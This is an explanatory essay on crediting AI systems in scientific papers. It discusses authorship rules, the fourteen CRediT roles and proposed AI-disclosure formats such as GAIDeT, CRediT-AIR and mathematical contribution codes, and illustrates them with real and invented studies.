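Whether an AI system can be an author is a separate question from whether authors can list it under a role. Under ICMJE's rules, a person can be a contributor without being an author. Similarly, an entry such as "software: Claude Code" could correctly record that Claude Code wrote the code, even if it fails every test of authorship.

Robert Pennock, a co-author of the *Frontiers* review, instead argues in an essay for American Scientist (2024) that AI systems "are not contributors" and that authors should list them as tools, in the way that film credits may mention Panavision equipment. In 1996 he proposed replacing the undifferentiated list of authors with similar credits that would state each person's role. He argues that such credits distribute blame as well as praise, because they show who was responsible for each part of the research. He regards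 authorship as a kind of endorsement, like signing the back of a cheque, by which scientists confirm that they have checked the work and will stand by it.

Pennock rightly points out that if a contribution statement lists an AI system under "formal analysis" next to several people, readers may think the system is accountable for the analysis, as the people are for their parts. Authors can prevent this by naming the person who checked the analysis and takes responsibility for it. The choice between "contributor" and "tool" then matters less, because Pennock also wants authors to disclose any substantive use of AI. A plain list of tools doesn't show how much the AI did, since "We used Claude Code" could describe a few corrected lines or the entire analysis.

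Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving AI agents tracking identifiers, similar to the serial numbers on laboratory equipment. They state that an identifier would not make an agent an author.

### Bylines and statements in practice

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring every paper to list an AI system as first author. The conference was openly an experiment in AI-led research, so readers were unlikely to mistake the first author for a person. But because every paper had to list an AI system first, readers could not tell from its place in the byline how much one paper's system had done compared with another's.

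Two papers from 2026 have ordinary bylines but unusual statements at the end. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, Ozaki (2026) tested how well 20 language models could help a journal's editors with tasks such as finding breaches of the submission guidelines. The byline names only Haruka Ozaki, a researcher at RIKEN in Japan. But a section near the end, titled "Author team composed of AI scientist(s) and human scientist(s)", lists both Ozaki and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Elsewhere the paper refers to a single author, for example where "the author" declares no conflict of interest.

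The contribution statement is much more informative than that heading. Ozaki posed the question, supplied the hardware, directed the scope, and reviewed and revised the manuscript. Claude Code designed the benchmark, wrote five test manuscripts with 58 deliberate defects, programmed and ran all 313 test conditions, analysed the results, made the figures and drafted the paper. According to the statement, Ozaki checked numbers against stored measurements and citations against the cited works, among other things, and takes responsibility for the content. The acknowledgements add that ChatGPT searched for literature and improved the wording, and that the models under test did not help write the paper.

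Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, studied whether Claude Opus 5 is more likely to repeat an unsupported claim that arrives as the result of a tool call. Justin Bronder, an independent researcher, is the sole author. He chose the research questions, made the final decisions about design and interpretation, and accepts responsibility for the paper. ChatGPT served as "research architect" and drafted the text, while Claude models reviewed the data, the claims and the writing. Bronder calls these systems "full research participants" but not authors, and also thanks them in the acknowledgements.

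The label "research participant" is unfortunate in a study of this kind, because it normally means someone whom researchers study. Claude Opus 5 was a participant in both senses, since it reviewed the research and was also its subject. Bronder's statement separates the two uses, but a reader who saw only the label could confuse them.

In both papers, a person chose the question and accepted responsibility, while AI systems did much of the research and wrote the first draft. Yet Ozaki includes the system in an "author team", and Bronder explicitly denies it authorship. Resnik and colleagues would reject Ozaki's term "AI scientist" because they think science depends on people who share values and can be trusted to keep to them. For a reader who wants to assess the results, though, the list of tasks is more useful than either label. Ozaki's list is better because "wrote the five manuscripts"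 describes a specific task, whereas "research architect" is vague.

### When people did little of the research

Ozaki and Bronder both have a reasonable claim to authorship. The harder case is a paper for which an AI system did nearly everything and no person made a substantial contribution to the research. Under strict authorship rules, that paper would have no eligible author.

Resnik and colleagues would avoid the problem by involving people more, preferably from the start. If the work is already finished, a person could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. This work may improve the paper and gives the person something specific to be responsible for. But it does not change who or what produced the central idea, so a byline with only that person's name could still mislead readers unless the paper also describes the AI system's part.

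In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The pseudonymous blogger "just a tourist" writes in *Unit Distance from Your Own Work* that the paper listed "OpenAI" as its sole author. That byline names neither the model that found the proof nor anyone who checked it.

OpenAI explained its reasoning in August, when it released ten further results. People had prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that found the proofs, and the model had then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". OpenAI attributes the mathematical arguments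 to the system but takes responsibility for their correctness.

This separates credit from accountability more openly than a conventional byline does. Readers also have to take less on trust, because a computer has checked the steps of the Lean proofs. People still have to answer for whether the formal statement matches the original problem and whether the paper properly credits earlier work.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to "an internal frontier model" and says that the repository includes protocols for revising and citing the papers. On 7 October, OpenAI announced the withdrawal of three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which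 the other two depended.

The model had produced the results, but OpenAI withdrew the papers. It quickly did what Resnik and colleagues ask of human authors in this respect. Their list of duties also includes answering other scientists' questions. A mathematician who is stuck on one step of a proof needs to reach a person who understands it, and a company's name does not identify such a person.

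## Describing AI work with the fourteen CRediT roles

When a paper mentions an AI system, readers need to know which tasks the system did. The CRediT roles are an obvious vocabulary to try, since many authors already use them to describe their colleagues' contributions. Five or six of the fourteen roles describe AI work well. The others either don't indicate how much judgement the system exercised or seem to assume that a person holds the role. Even a role that fits names only a kind of task, and readers usually need more detail.

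### How the standard treats AI

CRediT was designed for people. NISO tells authors to assign roles to "individuals" and recommends that contributors get a chance to confirm their roles. The example tasks that CRediT's standing committee published in 2026 mention AI only once, under formal analysis, where Hosseini and colleagues list "Applying AI and machine learning models to predict outcomes". The person who applies the model gets the role, and the model is an instrument, like a statistics package. NISO's official page for the *Software* role mentions AI only as one area of research that needs programming.

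Treating AI as an instrument makes sense for the kind of model the committee seems to have had in mind. The committee's examples came out of workshops held in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. "Predict outcomes" is a good description of a program that estimates which patients will relapse after an analyst has chosen the data, the outcome and the test of accuracy, but a poor one of an agent that made all three choices itself.

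Most of the CRediT definitions describe a task without specifying who does it, so authors can use them to describe an AI system's work without claiming that the system is a contributor in CRediT's sense. They will probably have to use the current wording for some time. Hosseini and colleagues agree that the roles need updating, partly because of AI, but write that a revision would take coordination, governance and resources that are "currently unavailable". They also worry that a longer list would be harder to use across disciplines.

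A role's wording covers an AI system's work if a person who did the same task would receive that role. The remaining problem is then what readers would infer from the entry.

### Code, data, figures and text

The software role includes "implementation of the computer code" and "testing of existing code components", which coding agents do routinely. The data curation role includes work to "annotate" and "scrub" data, which a language model does when it labels 10,000 comments by topic or puts dates into a consistent format. A model that turns results into a chart does what the visualization role describes. None of these definitions requires the contributor to understand the study's purpose or take responsibility for the study.

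Formal analysis, the "application of statistical, mathematical, computational, or other formal techniques", also fits, but it covers two different situations. In the committee's example, a person applies an AI model to data. An agent may instead choose a statistical test, run it and interpret the output. It would be clearer to name the AI system under this role only in the agent's case, and to describe a predictive model in the methods section like any other instrument.

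The original-draft role includes "substantive translation". If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and a language model translates it into English, both fit the role, and a reader who saw the model listed there would probably think it had composed the argument. Conversely, Xexéo (2026) points out in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that AI may provide conceptual support for a passage that contains none of its sentences. Neither writing role would then reveal the AI's influence.

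The committee's examples of review and editing include copy-editing and refining language, which chatbots often do. But the role's definition is the only one in CRediT that restricts who may do the work. It limits the role to "those from the original research group", presumably to exclude journal referees. A language model isn't a member of the research group, so on a strict reading the role belongs to the person who asked for the edits and decided which to keep. Authors who want to record the model's part can write that it edited the language.

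In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) give a rare role-by-role account of AI use in a real paper, rating AI involvement in their own study from 0 (none) to 5 (largely autonomous). Software, data curation and visualization received the highest ratings. Formal analysis, investigation and both writing roles received 3, meaning that AI contributed substantially but people were extensively involved. Conceptualization, methodology and validation received 2, and the remaining four roles received 0. These ratings are the judgements of two people about one paper, and both seem unusually well disposed towards AI, since they thank ChatGPT for its help at the end.

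Bianchini and Coroama cite usage figures from AI companies that show a broadly similar pattern. In June and July 2026, writing and communication accounted for more than 30% of scientific research requests to ChatGPT, while ideas and hypotheses accounted for 7%. Data analysis and modelling made up 42% of a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. But these figures only count requests, and one suggested hypothesis may affect a paper more than a hundred requests to shorten a sentence.

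The roles also overlap. Suppose a model reads 400 papers and enters each study's sample size in a spreadsheet. The committee lists "data extraction" under software, even if nobody writes a program, but collecting evidence is also investigation, and cleaning the resulting table is data curation. Solen and colleagues surveyed researchers and found that some considered CRediT too detailed, while others wanted finer-grained roles. Agents make roles harder to assign because a single request can start work under half a dozen of them, with no colleague who remembers where one task ended and the next began.

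### Ideas, methods, experiments and checks

Conceptualization covers "formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims". Suppose a psychologist asks a model for 50 hypotheses about sleep and memory and picks one to test. The committee's examples of this role include developing a hypothesis, as the model did, and identifying questions that "warrant research", as the psychologist did. Both contributions belong under conceptualization, but the entry would not show who proposed the hypothesis and who selected it. Other ideas develop over a long exchange, and the model's and researcher's contributions to them may not be clearly separable.

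*Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conceptualization role doesn't distinguish a researcher who had an original idea that contradicted the consensus from one who supplied a conventional problem statement that an automated pipeline would have produced anyway. CRediT has never measured originality, so a doctoral student who proposes the obvious next experiment gets the same role as one who overturns a theory. The missing information matters more when AI did most of the other work, because conceptualization may then be the human author's main claim to have contributed.

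Methodology, the "development or design of methodology", can cover both a general procedure and the choices made when applying it to a particular case. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that turned a photograph of a steel bracket into an engineering report in about 22 minutes. Wilke designed the general procedure. The agents then inferred the bracket's dimensions and material, proposed three ways it might be attached, and ran seven computer simulations of the stresses in it. They concluded that the bracket would fail and redesigned it. A person who had made these assumptions would expect some credit for methodology. To judge whether the assumptions were sensible, readers need to know that agents made them from a photograph.

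Investigation includes "performing the experiments", and Wilke's agents performed the simulations. The committee also counts searching and reviewing the literature as investigation. Reading and knowledge acquisition made up more than 35% of the scientific requests to ChatGPT in the figures above, so investigation could be one of the most common roles for AI. But much of that reading is probably background, which nobody would credit a person for either.

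A more serious problem is that the committee's examples include methods to "collect or generate data". A model that invents answers for 500 imaginary survey respondents has literally generated data, but a reader who sees "investigation" in a survey paper will expect that people gave the answers.

Validation means verifying that results and other outputs can be reproduced. An agent does this when it reruns an analysis from the raw data and gets the same number. The value of the check depends on how independent it is. In Wilke's system, one agent builds the digital model of the bracket and another compares it with the photograph, making its own count of the holes and other features. Both agents run on the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6, so they may miss the same errors. Wilke acknowledges that checks by language models create "a recursive verification challenge". Afterwards he measured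 the real bracket and reported the errors in the agents' dimensions. Both the agents' review and Wilke's measurements could be recorded as validation, but the measurements are much better evidence about the bracket's size.

Some validation checks only the form of the output, which does not show that a paper's conclusions are correct. *HIKMA* (2025) reports on an experimental conference in which an AI pipeline took 30 entries from a dataset to a published paper. Its CRediT section describes validation as "ensuring structural conformity and reproducibility across stages".

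### Supervision, administration, funding and resources

Only two of the fourteen definitions contain the word "responsibility". Supervision is "oversight and leadership responsibility", and project administration is "management and coordination responsibility". Both are good test cases for Wilke's system, in which an agent called the orchestrator keeps a checklist, sends tasks to other agents in order and returns work that fails a check. The committee's examples of supervision include setting milestones, tracking progress and ensuring the quality of deliverables. A person who did what the orchestrator does could fairly claim one or both roles.

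The case for keeping AI systems out of these roles therefore rests on the difference between doing a job and answering for it. The orchestrator does the job, but someone who looks for a study's supervisor usually wants a person to approach with a problem, so the orchestrator's work belongs in the methods section. Wilke himself insists that a registered engineer, not an autonomous system, however accurate, must sign off the report, because the signature carries personal legal liability.

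The CRediT section of *HIKMA* assigns the roles to stages of the pipeline instead of to named people. For example, supervision "ensured compliance with guardrails and workflow order", and project administration "coordinated scheduling". A system called AI Scholar Frontier produced the original drafts. Readers get an outline of the process, but they can't tell from the section who was in charge.

The wording of the funding acquisition role doesn't exclude AI as firmly as the wording of supervision does. Funders award grants to people and institutions, which sign for the money and account for it, but the committee's examples of the role also include identifying funders, drafting proposals and preparing budgets. A research administrator could earn the role through that work without holding the grant, and a language model can do much of it. Still, listing ChatGPT under funding acquisition because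 it helped with a proposal would be misleading, since most readers would think it had won the money.

Bianchini and Coroama reported no AI involvement in supervision, project administration or funding acquisition, and research administration made up less than 2% of the scientific requests to ChatGPT. This could change quickly as agents take over more scheduling and paperwork.

The Resources role covers the "provision" of materials, computing power or "other analysis tools", and an AI system could be one of the tools provided. The role then goes to whoever supplied the system, such as a colleague who paid for access to a model or set one up on the laboratory's own computers. Writing "Resources: Claude" would credit the tool instead of its supplier. An agent that books computing time and manages data storage is a borderline case, because the committee counts coordinating such resources as an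 example of the role.

### Details that a role leaves out

Suppose two papers both contain the entry "Formal analysis: Claude". The table shows how different the work behind it could be.

| Missing detail | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Degree of involvement | Suggested one statistical test | Planned and ran the whole analysis |
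| Instructions | A four-page analysis plan | "See what you can find" |
| Selection | Ran one analysis, which the authors reported | Ran 40 analyses, of which the authors reported one |
| Checking | A statistician recomputed every result | Nobody checked |

The version matters because models with the same brand name can make different mistakes, and a later reader may want to repeat the work or look for a known fault. Xexéo adds that disclosures often don't reveal whether prompts, logs, intermediate drafts or records of human review still exist. A CRediT role doesn't show the model version or whether these materials were kept.

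CRediT statements often omit the degree of involvement for people too. The optional marks "lead", "equal" and "supporting" show how much an AI system did, but not how independently it worked. An agent marked "lead" did more than anyone else in that role, but it may have followed detailed instructions or worked unattended overnight.

Selecting which results to report can change what a result means. If an agent tests 40 independent, false hypotheses at a 5% significance threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A paper that reports only one such result will look like it describes a single successful test. Researchers could always select results this way by hand, but an agent can run the other 39 tests in minutes, so people are less likely to remember them.

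The human side of the work varies just as much. Lu and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a researcher may relate to a pipeline's output:

- an idea-originator supplies the question without claiming to have verified what followed;
- an endorser reviews the output and accepts responsibility for it;
- a co-director steers the pipeline at identifiable stages;
- a full author verifies all the content.

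"Validation" beside a person's name suggests that they checked something, but it doesn't show what they checked or how thoroughly. A full author who traced every number could have the same entry as an endorser who read the final report. Formats designed for AI contributions record some of these details.

The omissions also limit what anyone can learn from large collections of CRediT statements. Bianchini and Coroama analysed the statements in 117,211 articles that *PLOS ONE* published between 2018 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, the share of a paper's authors credited with a given activity fell or stopped growing in most areas. By 2025, the share credited with writing was 2.7 percentage points lower than in 2022, after adjusting for team size and other characteristics. For teams of ten, that is roughly one fewer credited writer in every four papers. They suspect that researchers with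 a language model need less help from their colleagues.

They can't confirm this, because the statements don't show which teams used AI. They had to treat every team after November 2022 as having access to it, which left them with no comparison group. They also tried two programs meant to detect text written by language models, but these flagged manuscripts from before the models' launch. If a language model took over a colleague's role on one of these papers, the CRediT data would show only that one fewer person had that role.

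### Two readings of "Software"

Suppose Anna Berg studies hospital admissions and needs a program to merge duplicate patient records. She describes the job to a coding agent in two paragraphs. The agent writes 600 lines of code and a set of tests, and the code passes them all. Berg tries the program on 20 records for which she knows the right answer, finds no mistakes and accepts it without reading the code. Her contribution statement includes "Software: Anna Berg".

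Tom, who learned to read these statements before coding agents were common, concludes that Berg wrote the program. He sees that it treats two records as the same patient if the surname and date of birth match. He assumes that Berg considered this rule and found it safe, so he uses the program on his own data. Mei, who works with coding agents every day, takes the line to mean that Berg is responsible for the software and that an agent probably wrote it. She therefore checks the matching rule before using the program and finds that it merges the records of twins.

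Both readings are reasonable, and Berg has not lied. Her trial with 20 records counts as "testing of existing code components", and her two paragraphs might count as "designing computer programs", depending on how much they specified. If she had accepted the program without trying it, her claim to the role would depend entirely on those paragraphs, since CRediT has no role for approving someone else's work. Although the line is accurate, Tom has drawn a false conclusion from it, which affects his results.

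Replacing Berg's name with the agent's would correct Tom's mistake but hide that a person had tested the program and could answer questions about it. Listing both under the role name would not show which of them wrote the code and which tested it, but a sentence of explanation could.

In Wilke's paper, for example, the CRediT statement lists him, the sole author, under eleven of the fourteen roles, including software, validation and formal analysis. In a separate declaration, he states that he used Claude to implement the multi-agent pipeline, generate input files for the simulations and help with the manuscript. Readers can tell from the two statements that Claude wrote at least some of the code, but not how much Wilke wrote himself or how closely he inspected Claude's code, because he adds only that he reviewed and edited the content "as needed".

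Some readers may see only the roles. Crossref, which registers research articles and distributes data about them, is adding CRediT to the data it collects from publishers. Hosseini and colleagues expect this to carry the roles into other databases, including profiles on ORCID, a register of researchers. A profile like Wilke's could then list "Software" without the declaration that mentions Claude.

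## Statement formats made for AI contributions

A sentence beside a CRediT role can separate a person's work from an AI system's, but every team would word it differently. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed standard formats. Some add to CRediT, while others use their own levels or codes. Few journals have adopted any of them, so authors can mostly choose for themselves.

An invented study makes the formats easier to compare. Ruth Okafor, a transport researcher, gives Claude Opus 5 a year of records from a city's buses and asks why so many run late. The model suggests six explanations. She picks one, that buses lose time when drivers change over mid-route, and the model writes code to test it. Okafor runs the code and compares its output with 50 journeys she timed herself, all on one route. She writes the paper without AI help.

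### GAIDeT: a checklist of delegated tasks

GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy) is a list of tasks that researchers may hand over to generative AI. Yana Suchikova, of Berdyansk State Pedagogical University in Ukraine, published it with three colleagues in 2025. In *Taxonomy of Delegation*, Pinter and Suchikova (2025) trace the idea to an article about papers that had listed ChatGPT as an author. Suchikova thought another opinion piece for or against would change nothing, because researchers would still have no shared way to explain what an AI system did and who is responsible for it.

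Authors fill in a free online form, the *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*. They enter who delegated the tasks and which model they used, then tick tasks in eight groups. Most of these resemble CRediT roles, including one for supervision, but there are also groups for reviewing the literature and for ethics. The form turns their answers into a paragraph, which they paste into the manuscript, ideally just before the references. Okafor's would read roughly like this:

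> According to the GAIDeT taxonomy (2025), Ruth Okafor delegated these tasks to AI tools under full human oversight: idea generation; code generation. AI tool used: Claude Opus 5. Responsibility for the final manuscript rests entirely with the author.

Readers learn that Claude contributed to the idea and the code, which an ordinary CRediT statement would not show, but not that Okafor chose among six explanations or tested the code on 50 journeys. The words "full human oversight" come from the template, so they would appear even if she had tested nothing. She could describe her check in the form's optional comments box.

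Suchikova would like to see GAIDeT next to CRediT in every manuscript. In a comment below the interview, her co-designer Serhii Nazarovets suggests that journals print the GAIDeT declaration directly after the usual CRediT roles. A reader would then see "Software: Ruth Okafor" and the delegated code generation a line or two apart. The two lists conflict over supervision, which CRediT defines as a leadership responsibility and GAIDeT lists as a task that researchers can delegate.

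The designers chose tasks as the unit because tools change quickly, while an editor will still understand "code generation" in ten years. They oppose requiring prompts, which Springer Nature asks for. Suchikova argues that a project may involve hundreds of prompts, that nobody can reproduce an output from them without the same model version and settings, and that they often contain unpublished or confidential data. The confidentiality argument is persuasive, but the reproducibility argument is less so, because even prompts that can't reproduce an output show whether the researcher gave the model a detailed plan or a vague request.

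Three Ukrainian medical journals had piloted GAIDeT by September 2025. Suchikova proposes two signs of success after a year: at least 80% of a journal's submissions include a valid declaration, and editors less often have to ask authors exactly what the AI did. The second is the better test, since a journal can reach 80% just by making the form compulsory.

The template may be more than authors need for light use of AI. Its designers introduced their taxonomy in a blog post, Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT*, and disclosed there in one line that they had used ChatGPT-4 for translation, proofreading and editing. That line is shorter than the template and includes everything a blog reader would want.

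### CRediT-AIR: a rating beside each role

Bianchini and Coroama end their study of *PLOS ONE* contribution statements with a proposal that they "somewhat playfully" call CRediT-AIR, for AI Involvement Reporting. It keeps the fourteen CRediT roles and adds a column for the tool and another for the AI's involvement, on this scale:

- **0:** none
- **1:** occasional suggestions or minor help
- **2:** support for specific parts of the activity
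- **3:** a substantial contribution, with people extensively involved
- **4:** much of the activity, with people actively involved
- **5:** the whole activity, done largely autonomously

The ratings of their own paper, mentioned earlier, come from such a table. Grouped by who held each role, the full version comes to this:

| Roles | Held by | AI involvement | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization, methodology, validation | Both authors | 2 | ChatGPT, Claude |
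| Investigation | Both authors | 3 | Claude |
| Both writing roles | Both authors | 3 | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Formal analysis | Coroama | 3 | Claude |
| Software, data curation, visualization | Coroama | Above 3 | Claude |
| Resources, supervision, project administration, funding acquisition | Bianchini | 0 | None |

Every role that Coroama held alone involved Claude substantially, and every role that Bianchini held alone involved no AI. Readers could not have seen this from a CRediT statement and a separate AI declaration.

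The table has no row or column for people who are not authors. In the acknowledgements, Bianchini and Coroama thank Henry Sauermann for suggesting that they use CRediT data to study AI's effects, and say the research began with that idea. A reader who saw only the table would know that chatbots had some part in the conceptualization but not that Sauermann did.

Okafor's most important rows might look like this:

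| Role | Okafor | AI involvement | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | ✓ | 3 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Software | ✓ | 4 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Validation | ✓ | 0 | None |
| Writing – original draft | ✓ | 0 | None |

The zeros are useful because CRediT-AIR requires Okafor to make a declaration for every role. A GAIDeT declaration omits any task the author didn't tick, so readers can't tell whether she did it without AI or forgot to mention it.

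The other numbers are harder to choose because the scale combines how much the AI did with how independently it worked. Claude wrote all the code after one request, which suggests a 5 for software, but Okafor tested it, which suggests a 4. An agent that ran one of ten experiments overnight without supervision would get a 2 for its small share of the investigation but a 5 for its autonomy. Two columns would separate these, but would make the form longer. The table also has no place for the six explanations or the 50 timed journeys.

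### Braun's CRediT-AI and IBM's questionnaire

A format with a very similar name appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Braun (2026), in *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?*, proposes CRediT-AI. His employer, an institute in Vienna, summarizes its aims in IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*: authors should make AI involvement transparent, specify where it shaped human contributions, and keep responsibility for scientific claims with people. Okafor could meet all three aims in a few sentences attached to her own roles:

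> Conceptualization: Ruth Okafor, who chose the hypothesis from six that Claude Opus 5 proposed. Software: Claude Opus 5 wrote the analysis code; Okafor tested it. Okafor is responsible for all claims in the paper.

This version mentions her choice among the six explanations, which neither GAIDeT nor CRediT-AIR would prompt her to report. But she included it only because she thought of it, and her sentences would be hard to compare by computer with those in many other papers.

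IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit is for any kind of work, not just research papers. CRediT and the Creative Commons copyright licences both inspired it. According to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, the user answers three questions: how much work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit then produces a long or short statement. The IBM researchers gave the short statement for one of their own papers as "AIA No AI 1.0", meaning that they wrote it without AI. Okafor would answer that she and Claude shared the work, that Claude contributed ideas and code, and that she reviewed and approved the result. The statement would not tell readers how she reviewed it.

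The question about relative amounts is the weakest of the three. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do) reports interviews with 12 people who worked on AI products at a large company. One imagined a text for which a person had made all the connections and an AI had written every word, and said it was "hard to give that a number". Okafor's study has the reverse problem, because she wrote every word of a paper about Claude's hypothesis.

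### Four levels, from tool to autonomous discoverer

In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Caparelli Piochi proposes one label for the AI system's part in the research. The label determines where and how authors give credit.

| Level | What the AI system does | Example | Form of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out specified computations | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Citation or mention in the methods section |
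| 2. Assistant | Suggests or filters options; a person decides | Brainstorming with a language model | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments; a person validates them | AI "co-scientists" | Structured AI contribution statement |
| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish and originates the core findings | Autonomous laboratories | Mandatory section on the AI contributor, plus a statement of human accountability |

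*Credit Where Credit Is Due* rejects AI authorship at every level. For levels 3 and 4, it recommends requiring a section that identifies the system, its role, how people validated its work and any known limitations. Named people must also take responsibility for specific aspects of the paper.

Okafor's study could be at level 2 or level 3. Claude suggested options and she decided, as at level 2, but it also generated a hypothesis that she then validated, as at level 3. If she chooses level 2, one line in the acknowledgements is enough. If she chooses level 3, she has to write something like this:

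> Level 3. System: Claude Opus 5. Role: proposed the hypothesis and wrote the analysis code. Human validation: Ruth Okafor compared the code's output with 50 journeys she had timed. Known limitations: all 50 journeys were on one route. Okafor takes responsibility for the hypothesis, the code and the conclusions.

This version of her statement would help a sceptical reader most, because it describes the check and its main weakness. That detail comes from the headings, and the level number adds very little. A journal could require the same headings for any substantial AI contribution and drop the levels. That would also remove the temptation to choose level 2 to save work. It is unfortunate that the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is so blurred, because Caparelli Piochi calls it "the consequential one".

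Autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the AI's reasoning often don't increase together, although the levels are defined as if they did. AlphaFold, the example for level 1, is a large neural network whose reasoning is hard to follow. An agent may work unattended for hours on routine data cleaning, while a chatbot may supply the central idea of a paper in one short reply.

### Codes for mathematical results

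Tian and Narayanan work in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, where AI systems have recently helped settle several open conjectures. In *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), they describe such work by giving each result five codes.

| Code | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| F: formulating the problem | F-0: a person supplied it | F-2: the AI found the question, given only a broad field, and explained why it mattered |
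| S: finding the solution | S-0: direct prompting | S-2: an automated process, for example with several agents or repeated evaluation |
| A: checking the reasoning | A-0: nobody completely checked it | A-3: a proof assistant such as Lean checked it |
| N: certifying computations | N-0: the proof does not depend on any | N-3: someone independently reproduced the certificate, or a formal proof includes it |
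| T: writing the explanation | T-0: the AI produced the final text | T-2: people led the writing |

The format also defines values in between. F-1 means a person asked an initial question and the AI proposed a conjecture or reformulation that changed the direction of the research. S-1 means researchers had a long exchange with a model. A-1 means the authors or their collaborators checked the whole argument, and A-2 means an independent expert did. N-1 is ordinary numerical evidence, such as a simulation, while N-2 is a rigorous computation that proves a precise finite claim. T-1 means the authors revised an AI draft.

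The scheme's main advantage is that it separates who produced an argument from who checked it. It also separates the two kinds of checking, which a phrase like "verified by computer" would blur. The codes don't describe how much credit the people or the AI deserve, and Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits.

Tian and Narayanan's coding of a paper by Dimitris Papailiopoulos shows why this is useful. He used AI agents to estimate, to within a hundredth of a bit, how much information can pass through a channel that randomly loses some of the bits sent. He posed the question, and agents developed the proof and wrote the manuscript under his direction. Tian and Narayanan coded the paper F-0, S-2, A-0, N-2 and T-0. The numerical parts have rigorous certificates, but he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning.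 They treat the result as provisional, because the numbers could be correct even if the argument connecting them to the channel is unsound.

One paper may need more than one set of codes. Mahdavifar and Beirami reported a theorem that AI systems had proved under their direction. They also reported an extension, for which they chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence themselves. Tian and Narayanan coded the theorem and the extension separately.

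They coded 24 results using the authors' public accounts. A dash means the disclosure gave too little information to assign a code, and an asterisk marks an inferred code. For 11 results, they could not tell how the researchers had used AI to find the solution, and for nine, they could not assign a code for checking the reasoning. Only three results have all five codes assigned without inference, and one of those is Tian's own. The dashes are perhaps the most useful feature of the scheme, since they show what the authors did not report.

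Okafor would use the codes F-1, S-0, N-1 and T-2. F-1 usefully shows that Claude's suggestion shaped the hypothesis. But A hardly applies, because her paper contains statistics, not a proof. None of the codes records that the model wrote the program, or even that the model was Claude. Researchers outside mathematics could still record origin and checking separately, but they would need different codes for the checks.

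### Whether two people would fill in a form alike

Apparently no one has published a test in which several people filled in one of these formats for the same project. Such a test would be fairly simple. A dozen researchers could receive the same chat logs, code history and manuscript, complete the form separately, and compare their answers.

Okafor's study suggests where they would disagree. She could give software a rating of 4 or 5 and choose level 2 or 3, depending on which phrase in the definition she considers more important. Task lists are probably more reliable than ratings, because whether a model wrote code is more a matter of fact than whether people were "actively" or "extensively" involved.

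Researchers have also studied the related problem of how people read disclosures. Mohapatra and Pruthi had three people annotate 100 disclosures and compared their answers, as part of checking a language model's annotations. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), researchers read the AI-use statements of 160 papers and sorted all but one into four levels by the most that the AI had done: writing, code, research help, or acting as an agent. They put 24 in the agent level. Wording varied greatly within each level and was sometimes ambiguous. For instance, help with "writing this paper" could mean polishing the text or helping with the research. They assigned ambiguous statements to the lowest level that the wording allowed, so they may have undercounted the agent level.

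A standard form would remove only some of this ambiguity, since authors would still have to interpret the options. Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that their codes involve subjective judgement, and they invite corrections through a website.

Consistency matters particularly for CRediT-AIR because Bianchini and Coroama also want to use its data for research, for example to find out whether papers with heavy AI involvement in software have fewer human programmers. If one team gives a 3 where another would give a 4, differences between fields in a large collection of ratings could come from how people use the scale.

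### Whether CRediT itself should cover AI

Authors can already print a CRediT-AIR table in a paper without anyone's permission. Getting journals and databases to collect the same information is much harder, but it would be easier if CRediT covered AI involvement. Kim Eggleton of IOP Publishing made this point in a comment on Suchikova's interview, asking whether GAIDeT could expand CRediT instead of being a new standard. Nazarovets replied that he sees GAIDeT as an "extension layer". He is also looking for journals willing to include GAIDeT declarations in the data they send to Crossref.

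Crossref is already preparing to distribute CRediT roles. If it distributed information about AI involvement with them, a database that listed Okafor under "software" could also show that Claude wrote the code. Bianchini and Coroama argue more broadly that the boundary between tools and contributors is blurring and that a record of scientific work should reflect this. Their format recognizes AI contributions without making the systems authors.

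Adding a fifteenth role called "AI use" to CRediT would be the simplest change but the least informative, because a translated abstract and a generated proof would get the same label. A column beside the existing roles would show which kind of task the AI did. It would still not record the history of a particular section or paragraph because, as Xexéo points out, CRediT describes contributions to a whole work.

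CRediT's standing committee is cautious about any revision. Hosseini and colleagues cite the shortage of resources, the risk of an unwieldy list, and the variety of changes that researchers have proposed. They take this variety as evidence that people see research from the viewpoint of their own discipline and role, so no single list is likely to satisfy everyone. AI is also one of several developments since 2015 that CRediT's roles don't fully reflect, along with data-intensive science and the growing recognition of community and teaching work.

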